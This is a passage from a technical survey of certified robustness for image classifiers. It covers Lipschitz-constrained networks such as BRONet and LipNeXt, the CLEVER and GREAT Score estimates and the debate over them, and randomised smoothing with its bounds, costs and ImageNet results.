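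$$m(x+\delta)\ \ge\ m(x)-\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2, \qquad \text{certified radius} = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Suppose a network has L = 1 and classifies an image correctly with a margin of 0.5. The certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354, which is 90/255. No ℓ2 change smaller than this can alter the label.

Papers on these certificates usually report CIFAR-10 results at ℓ2 budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The image in the example counts as certified at 72/255 but not at 108/255, which needs a margin of about 0.60. Even at 108/255, an attacker who spreads the budget evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can change each colour value by only about 2/255, so the results below are not comparable with certified accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

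### Why ordinary networks get useless bounds

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard. An upper bound is easy to find, because the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

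The product is usually far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. If one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing. Their true constant is therefore 1, but the product of their constants is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is 4^10, or about a million. Since L is in the denominator, the certified radius is then about a million times too small.

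A large margin does not guarantee robustness when the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, yet a change to the image of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24.

### Building a network with a known constant

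If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Dividing each layer's weights by their largest singular value achieves this, but the layer then shrinks its input along every singular direction with a smaller singular value. A component that each layer halves is about a thousand times smaller after ten layers, which makes it hard to get a useful margin between class scores.

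Researchers therefore use orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix I. An early method from 2017 added a penalty for departures from this condition to the training loss, which brings the weights close to orthogonal but does not guarantee it. BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues designed, instead builds each W from a matrix V that training can change freely:

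$$W = I - 2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

This W is orthogonal for every V whose columns are independent. It reverses the directions that V's columns span and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both have length 5. Image networks mostly use convolutions. BRONet makes these orthogonal by converting the image to frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency.

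*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this conversion, which is slow and needs high-precision arithmetic. During training, it multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a very nearly orthogonal matrix close to the identity, then removes the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the training images. The paper also proves that a single-channel convolution, with the image's edges joined, preserves length only if all it does is shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions. Instead, it shifts some of its values by one position up, down, left or right and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

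The step between the matrix multiplications can also shorten a vector. A ReLU, for example, turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), which reduces its length from 5 to 3. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of some entries, and other networks sort the entries in pairs. Both operations preserve length.

#### Training for large margins

Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not have to limit which labels a network can return. Dividing all of a network's logits by its constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same labels. But the margins shrink by the same factor, so the certificates may be tiny. Training has to produce large margins without simply scaling up the logits.

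A common approach subtracts an offset from the correct logit before computing the cross-entropy loss. For a network with L = 1 and a target radius of 108/255, a typical offset is √2 × 108/255, or about 0.60. An image with a margin of 0.5 then has a margin of −0.1 in the loss, so training keeps increasing the margin.

Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small constant cannot have large margins on all its training images at once. Their logit annealing loss therefore reduces the weight of images that already have a comfortable margin:

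$$L_{\text{LA}} = -T\,(1-p_y)^{\beta}\,\log p_y$$

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class after subtracting the offset and dividing the logits by a temperature T. The constant β controls how quickly an image loses weight as p_y approaches 1. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius rose from 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.284 with this loss. On CIFAR-10, the loss made little difference to BRONet, whose certified accuracy rose from 70.2% to 70.6% at 36/255 and fell from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255. It helped more on ImageNet, where certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 17.5% to 19.6%.

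### Current results

The CIFAR-10 table lists networks trained with and without extra images from a diffusion model. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 budget.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
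| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra training images helped more than the newer design. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 percentage points, while LipNeXt at about the same size gained 3.4 points over BRONet. Without extra images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt improved accuracy on unaltered images but lowered certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains will need ever larger amounts of data.

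On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and for one of 1, which is enough to change a single colour value from zero to full brightness:

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | ℓ2 budget | Unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
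| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3% at 36/255, which is true when LipNeXt is compared with the BRONet trained without extra images. Compared with the BRONet trained with extra images, LipNeXt leads by half a point and is about 23 times as large. Its lead at a budget of 1 is clearer, but the only comparison is with LiResNet, an older and much smaller network. In a separate test on 400 ImageNet classes at this budget, widening LipNeXt fourfold raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

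These networks are still much less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones. MobileNet, a small network from 2017, reaches 70.6% on ImageNet.

### Why attention has no such constant

Many leading image models are transformers, which divide the image into patches. An attention layer replaces each patch's values with a weighted average over all patches, and it computes the weights from products of the patches' values. Because of these products, the layer's sensitivity grows with the magnitude of its input.

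Suppose there are two patches with one value each, u and v, and every weight matrix is 1. The layer's output for the first patch is

$$\frac{e^{u\cdot u}\,u + e^{u\cdot v}\,v}{e^{u\cdot u}+e^{u\cdot v}}$$

At u = 0, the derivative of this output with respect to u is 1/2 + v²/4. It equals 25.5 for v = 10 and about 2,500 for v = 100, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers every input. Kim and colleagues proved the general result in 2021. Restricting pixels to between 0 and 1 makes the constant finite, but it may be far too large to be useful.

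Replacing the products with squared distances between patches gives attention a finite constant, although the bound gets worse as the number of patches grows. Other designs replace several transformer components at once. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet achieved certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt has the general layout of a transformer but uses shifts instead of attention.

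### CLEVER: estimating the constant

Most networks have no useful known Lipschitz constant. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating one by random sampling. Their CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) can be computed for any network whose gradients are available, without running an attack.

The theory behind it is sound. Let c be the class the network predicts for an image x_0, and let j be another class. The steepest slope of the difference between their logits, within a distance R of the image, is

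$$L_j = \max_{\|x-x_0\|_2\le R}\ \left\|\nabla\left(z_c-z_j\right)(x)\right\|_2$$

No change to x_0 smaller than both R and (z_c(x_0) − z_j(x_0))/L_j can turn the prediction into j. This bound doesn't need the factor √2 because L_j already limits how fast the difference between the two logits can change. L_j can also be much smaller than a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, since it covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

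If L_j were known exactly, this would be a certificate. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within R = 5 of the image, compute the length of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 points.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is one of three types of distribution that maxima of many random samples can approach, and it has a finite upper end.
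4. Take the upper end as the estimate of L_j, divide the logit difference by it, and cap the result at 5.

The probability that a maximum is at most y, for y below the upper end a, is

$$G(y) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{k}\right)$$

where b and k describe the spread and shape. The fitted a can be larger than any gradient in the sample, which is the advantage over simply taking the largest. To cover attacks that accept any wrong label, CLEVER repeats the calculation for every other class and takes the smallest score.

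One batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3 on a 2017 graphics card. At that speed, 500 batches take 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3 for each pair of image and wrong class, but Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the maxima, and for nearly every image the test did not reject it. This supports the fit to the sampled data, but it cannot show how large the gradients are in regions the samples missed. They prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient's length takes only a finite number of values, each with a probability proportional to the volume where it occurs. The largest value may occupy a tiny volume, and its existence cannot be inferred from the smaller values.

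If CLEVER gives a score of 0.6 but an attack fools the network with a change of 0.5, the score is too high to be a safe radius. On ImageNet, the Carlini and Wagner ℓ2 attack, aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, found such errors for 2% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50 and 23% on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small in the Inception-v3 cases. These percentages are minimums, since a better attack could expose more errors.

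### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that CLEVER fails because of gradient masking, as many attacks do. His example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit of brightness. The rounding barely alters an image, but it makes the combined function flat almost everywhere, so every gradient CLEVER samples is zero. The network then appears perfectly robust, although it is no harder to fool than before.

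A staircase function has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and CLEVER's theory does not cover it. To address this, Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the function a finite constant. Narrowing the ramps increases that constant and reduces the chance of sampling a point on a ramp.

Suppose steep gradients fill one ten-millionth of the region around an image. The chance that 512,000 independent samples all miss them is

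$$(1-10^{-7})^{512{,}000} \approx 0.95$$

CLEVER would therefore sample no steep gradients 95% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 30 million samples.

The real problem may be worse, because CLEVER estimates the steepest slope near an image almost entirely from points far away from it. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, so half of all points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around an image are more than 4.99 away from it. The adversarial examples that matter are often less than 0.5 away, and a ball of that radius contains only 10^-3072 of the larger ball's volume.

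Goodfellow also points out that computers store numbers with finite precision, so a saturated neuron's true gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, much as happens with the softmax in defensive distillation. CLEVER gives no warning of this, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

### The reply and the extensions

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER computes gradients from the logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect the score. It also argues that random points are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients around the image. As for the staircase, it describes CLEVER as a tool for network designers, who know what their defence does and so can use BPDA, which runs the real defence but ignores it when computing gradients.

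They tested this on a DenseNet with 121 layers and 100 ImageNet images. One defence reduced each colour from 256 levels to eight, and the other applied JPEG compression. These are the average ℓ2 scores for three choices of wrong label:

| Input transformation | Second most likely label | Random label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
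| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

With BPDA, the transformations lowered the scores instead of inflating them. This answers the staircase example for a user who knows about the staircase. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew about the masking and removed it. BPDA does not help when masking arises during training, because there is no separate step to replace.

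With BPDA, the score is also no longer an estimate of a safe radius for the defended network. Rounding to eight levels can turn a change of one brightness step into a change of 32, and the gradients of the network without the rounding do not limit the effect of such a jump.

The second extension uses curvature. If γ is the difference between the two logits, b the length of its gradient at the image itself, and a the largest curvature nearby, then

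$$z_c(x_0+\delta)-z_j(x_0+\delta)\ \ge\ \gamma - b\,\|\delta\|_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad \text{radius} = \frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}$$

This needs a network with smooth neurons in place of ReLUs. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average score against the second most likely label was 0.026, compared with 0.024 for the original method and 0.101 for the attack. Against a random label, the new score was 0.036, lower than the original's 0.049. CLEVER still has to estimate the quantity a by sampling, so narrow regions of high curvature can mislead it in the same way.

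### Testing the objection on real defences

Distilled networks scored better on CLEVER than ordinary ones, even though distillation masks their gradients. The table gives average ℓ2 results for a random wrong label. The third defence, the bounded ReLU, caps a neuron's output at a fixed limit.

| Network | MNIST: attack distance | MNIST: CLEVER | CIFAR-10: attack distance | CIFAR-10: CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
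| Ordinary | 2.005 | 1.227 | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| Distilled | 2.240 | 1.340 | 0.624 | 0.307 |
| Bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 0.303 | 0.103 |

The results for the distilled networks do not support the objection. Larger logits alone do not change the score, because the margin and its gradient grow by the same factor. The Carlini and Wagner attack also needed larger changes to fool the distilled networks, so their better scores probably reflect a small but real difference in robustness. Weng and colleagues concluded that the defence makes networks more resilient, but the distilled CIFAR-10 network is still easy to attack, since a change of 0.624 on average can fool it.

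The bounded ReLU on MNIST fits the objection much better. Its CLEVER score was more than double the ordinary network's, but the attack needed slightly smaller changes than it did on the ordinary network. The average score exceeded the average attack distance, so it was too high for at least some images. A bounded ReLU has zero gradient above its limit as well as below zero, which is the kind of flatness Goodfellow described. Its score also depended more on the number of samples than any other network's. Weng and colleagues did not investigate the cause, so masking is a likely but unproven explanation.

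CLEVER can also be too high on an undefended network. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and smooth neurons, the average score against the second most likely label was 0.599, while the attack succeeded with an average change of 0.262.

### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a measure that needs neither an attack nor gradients. A generative model produces many images with known labels, and the classifier returns its probabilities for each. The score is the average of

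$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\ \max\left(p_y - \max_{j\ne y} p_j,\ 0\right)$$

over these images. The factor comes from a theorem about functions averaged over Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues present the average as a certified level of robustness over everything the generative model can produce, and they report that it ranks the defences on RobustBench in much the same order as attacks do. It is also very fast, since each image needs only one classification.

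The formula ignores how the network behaves near each image. If an undefended CIFAR-10 network assigns 95% probability to the correct class and 2% to the next, the image contributes 1.17 to the average. Carlini and Wagner fooled ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with an average ℓ2 change of 0.33, so 1.17 cannot be a safe radius for a typical image. The average can also be high when some images score low, and it depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

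Unlike CLEVER, the score also changes with the scale of the logits. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the formula gives 0.95. Multiplying the logits by ten raises this to the maximum, 1.25, without changing any predicted label. Defensive distillation increases the logits in this way. A high rank correlation among networks trained in similar ways does not rule out this problem.

### The probability of failure under random changes

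In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues asked how likely a random change within the budget is to cause an error. A network is probabilistically robust at an image if this probability is below a chosen limit.

Simple sampling can give a guarantee of this kind. If 30,000 independent random changes cause no errors, the probability of failure is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. Much smaller probabilities would need far too many samples, so Webb and colleagues used multilevel splitting, which approaches the failures in stages:

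1. Draw a set of random changes and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the changes with the lowest margins, for example the lowest tenth.
3. Copy the ones kept and move each copy at random, rejecting any move that leaves the budget or raises the margin above the worst value kept.
4. Repeat until enough of the changes cause an error, and multiply the shares kept at each stage.

If each stage keeps a tenth of the samples, estimating a failure probability of 10^-20 takes about 20 stages. Simple sampling would need more than 10^20 draws to expect one failure.

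This measure suits random faults such as sensor noise, provided that the chosen distribution resembles the real faults. It is a poor measure of robustness to an attacker. For example, if a linear classifier's decision boundary is an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image, a change drawn uniformly from the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 crosses the boundary with a probability below 10^-190, but an attacker can cross it by moving just over 0.5 straight towards it. Multilevel splitting can also miss failures if the margin does not fall gradually on the way to them, so an estimate of zero does not prove that there are none. Randomised smoothing also samples random changes, but it yields a safe radius.

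## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one with a provable safe radius. It needs only the labels that the original classifier, called the base model, returns, so the base model can have any size or design. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the base model on each copy and returns the most common label:

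$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ P\left(f(x+\nu)=c\right), \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here f is the base model, g is the smoothed classifier, and ν is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each colour value. If an attacker changes the image slightly, all the noisy copies shift by the same amount, which can alter only a limited share of the votes. A large majority therefore guarantees that no small change can alter the result.

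### From privacy to a tight bound

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from a standard for protecting people whose records are in a database. A randomised computation is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to the values in one of the network's layers, then averages each class's score over many runs. If A_k is the average score of class k, and a and b are the privacy parameters for a given budget, the label k is safe when

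$$A_k(x) > e^{2a}\max_{i\ne k}A_i(x) + (1+e^{a})\,b$$

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the leading score must exceed 0.03 plus 2.72 times the runner-up's score. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass this test, but 0.6 and 0.25 do not.

PixelDP was the first certified defence to work with a large ImageNet network, but its bound was loose. Li and colleagues soon found a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the best bound that the vote shares alone allow. If the base model returns the most likely class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no ℓ2 change smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's label, where

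$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

### Why the theorem holds

The base model's errors may fall anywhere, as long as they affect no more than 1 − p_A of the noisy copies. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that the worst arrangement puts all the errors on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ, because shifting the copies by δ increases the share in that region the most.

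Only the position along the direction of δ now matters. The flat boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image, so after the change the winning class still has a vote share of at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, this share is 91% after a change of 0.5 and 63% after a change of 1.0. It falls to 50% at about 1.16. With more than two classes, the runner-up's share can rise in the same way as the winner's falls. The two shares are equal at R, which explains the factor of one half in the formula.

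Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any change larger than R, some base model with the same vote shares would let the attacker succeed. A larger certificate therefore requires more information about the base model. For a linear classifier with two classes, R equals the distance to the decision boundary.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 194.

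### Computing a certificate

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and choose the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise, abstain.

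Step 2 uses new copies because reusing the first sample would give too high an estimate for a class that won partly by luck. Step 4 assumes that all remaining votes go to a single rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula. If "cat" gets 99,100 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound on p_A is just above 0.99. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

Assuming a single rival can underestimate robustness. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can certify an image even when the winner has less than half the votes. If the winner has 45% of the votes, the runner-up has 10% and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29, whereas the simplified procedure abstains. The difference matters more at high noise levels, where the votes are more scattered.

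The sample size also limits the radius. If all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5, even if the base model returns the same label for every image. Certifying a radius of 2.5 at this noise level would require about 24 million copies.

### Results on ImageNet

An ordinary network rarely recognises an image under this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base model on noisy images. The best noise level depends on the radius to be certified. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 67% accuracy on unaltered images. A radius of 3 required σ = 1, which gave 12% certified accuracy and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 44%.

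Later work improved the base model. SmoothAdv trains it on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier, and MACER trains it to increase the certified radius directly. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead keeps an ordinary classifier and puts a denoising network in front of it. The two together form the base model, so the theorem still applies.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. They found the point in the model's noise schedule that matches the chosen σ, removed the noise in one step, and passed the result to a standard pretrained classifier. Purification defences use similar models but have no proof of robustness, and stronger attacks have defeated them.

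The table gives ImageNet results, which Carlini and colleagues collected from the original papers:

| Method | Unaltered images | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 67.0% | 49.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| MACER | 68.0% | 57.0% |
| Denoised smoothing | 60.0% | 33.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The figures for Cohen and colleagues come from 500 images and those for the diffusion denoiser from 1,000, so differences of a point or two mean little. The denoiser's 14-point lead over MACER is much larger, but its ImageNet classifier was trained on more images than the others.

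A test on CIFAR-10 suggests that the extra data are not essential. Carlini and colleagues achieved 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.0% for one trained on more data. Briefly training the smaller classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%.

Diffusion models also make better denoisers because they train on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier reached 60.1% accuracy when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% when the denoiser was trained on the full range.

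At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the diffusion method certified 54.3% of ImageNet images. The Lipschitz network LipNeXt certified 22.4% at the same radius, though without extra training images. At a radius of 3, the diffusion method certified only 13.1%, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest this is because the denoiser adds details of other classes when the noise is strong. They also used only 10,000 copies per image, which lowers the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ.

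#### Improvements since 2022

Several later methods try to correct the denoiser's mistakes. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise:

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\text{true noise} - \text{estimated noise})$$

The noise terms in this formula have a standard deviation of 1. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes this error especially harmful, using steps like those of PGD, and train the classifier on the resulting denoised images. They claim the highest certified accuracy yet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) also trains the classifier on denoised images, but uses the classifier's confidence to leave out those that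 no longer show the original class.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) replaced the denoiser and the classifier with a single network. They first trained it to produce similar internal values for versions of an image with slightly different amounts of noise, then trained it to predict the labels. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher than Carlini and colleagues' when averaged over all radii, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii. The improvement at radius 0.5 is therefore probably smaller than the average.

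As with certified training, the choice of training method cannot invalidate these certificates, provided that the developers ran the certification procedure correctly.

### The cost per image

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card, and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet images normally used for testing would take about 64 days.

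A diffusion denoiser makes each vote slower. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second on a more powerful card, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image with a batch size of 32. If this is the time for a whole batch, 10,000 copies take about eight minutes.

Denoising in several steps can take much more computation. DensePure (2022) combines it with several votes on each noisy copy, and Lei and colleagues found that it took 52 minutes to process one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies. Their own network processes each copy in one pass. They report that it takes about as much computation as methods without a denoiser and, on average, one eighty-fifth as much as the diffusion-based methods.

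Extra votes help on some images and hurt on others. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy. With two classes, a majority of five independent votes is right 94% of the time for an image where the base model is right on 80% of the noisy copies, but only 32% of the time for an image where it is right on 40% of them.

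*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims to make certification nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network around each image. For ℓ1 changes, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values, it reports 86.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3. The best earlier method it lists fell from 69.8% to 29.2% over the same range. The new figures need some caution because a radius calculated from an approximation is guaranteed for the real network only if the method also bounds the approximation's error.

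Predicting a class takes far fewer copies than certifying the prediction. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified each ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, with 65% accuracy. Their procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system has to take a vote for every prediction. Running the base model once instead would save time, but the certificate would not cover the result, even for an image that was certified by voting.

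Even then, an attacker may be able to make the prediction procedure abstain inside the certified radius, because a change just smaller than R can leave the vote nearly even. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the winner keeps at least 63% of the votes for any change up to 1.0, and a few hundred copies are usually enough to detect such a majority.

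The guarantee is also probabilistic. Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate requires many more copies. Brau and colleagues describe the heavy computation and the probabilistic guarantee as smoothing's two main drawbacks.

Reducing the failure probability takes less computation than Hu and colleagues suggest. If all votes agree, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius requires only twice as many noisy copies of the image. Keeping the sample at 100,000 copies instead lowers the maximum radius for σ = 0.5 from 1.91 to 1.82. Smoothing still needs thousands of passes per image, whereas a Lipschitz certificate needs only one. These probabilities also assume that the computer samples and adds the noise exactly, which rounding errors can prevent.

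### High dimensions and the ℓ∞ norm

The theorem gives an ℓ2 radius. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all d colour values at once, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Because the ℓ2 bound is tight, a certificate based only on Gaussian noise and vote shares cannot guarantee an ℓ∞ radius larger than the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet covers ℓ∞ changes of only about a third of one brightness step.

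Smoothing can still compete with certified training at small ℓ∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 is enough to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and colleagues tested certified 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least that many at 2/255. Certified training for that budget reached about 65%, without extra data.

At 8/255 the required radius rises to 1.74. The best networks in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) certify about 23% of images at a radius of 1.75, while SortNet, which works directly with ℓ∞, certifies 40.4% at 8/255. On ImageNet, 8/255 would need a radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies takes a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the highest noise level in these experiments.

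Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images can tolerate more noise. If a 224 × 224 image shows the same scene as a 56 × 56 one, averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the noise, which makes the ℓ2 radius four times as large. The square root of d also grows by a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Extra pixels alone therefore need not make smoothing worse, but the usual ℓ∞ budgets remain unachievable on ImageNet, where accuracy is already low at σ = 1.

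Too much noise can also remove a class from the smoothed classifier's predictions. Suppose a class occupies a strip of width 1, with another class on both sides. Once σ exceeds about 0.74, more than half of an image's noisy copies fall outside the strip even when the image is in the middle, so the smoothed classifier never returns that class. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that for a bounded class region, the largest radius that any noise level can certify shrinks as the dimension grows. In its experiments, the average certified radius rose with σ until σ reached a value between 0.5 and 1, then fell.

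### Average certified radius

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. This average can rise even when a classifier gets worse on difficult images. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same label. The other gives the correct label on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. Their average radii depend on the number of copies:

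| Noisy copies | Always the same label | Correct on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the useless classifier always has the higher average. With the usual 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9, while the other classifier's average cannot exceed 1.28.

Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76 to the certified radius, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.49 adds nothing because the certification procedure still abstains.

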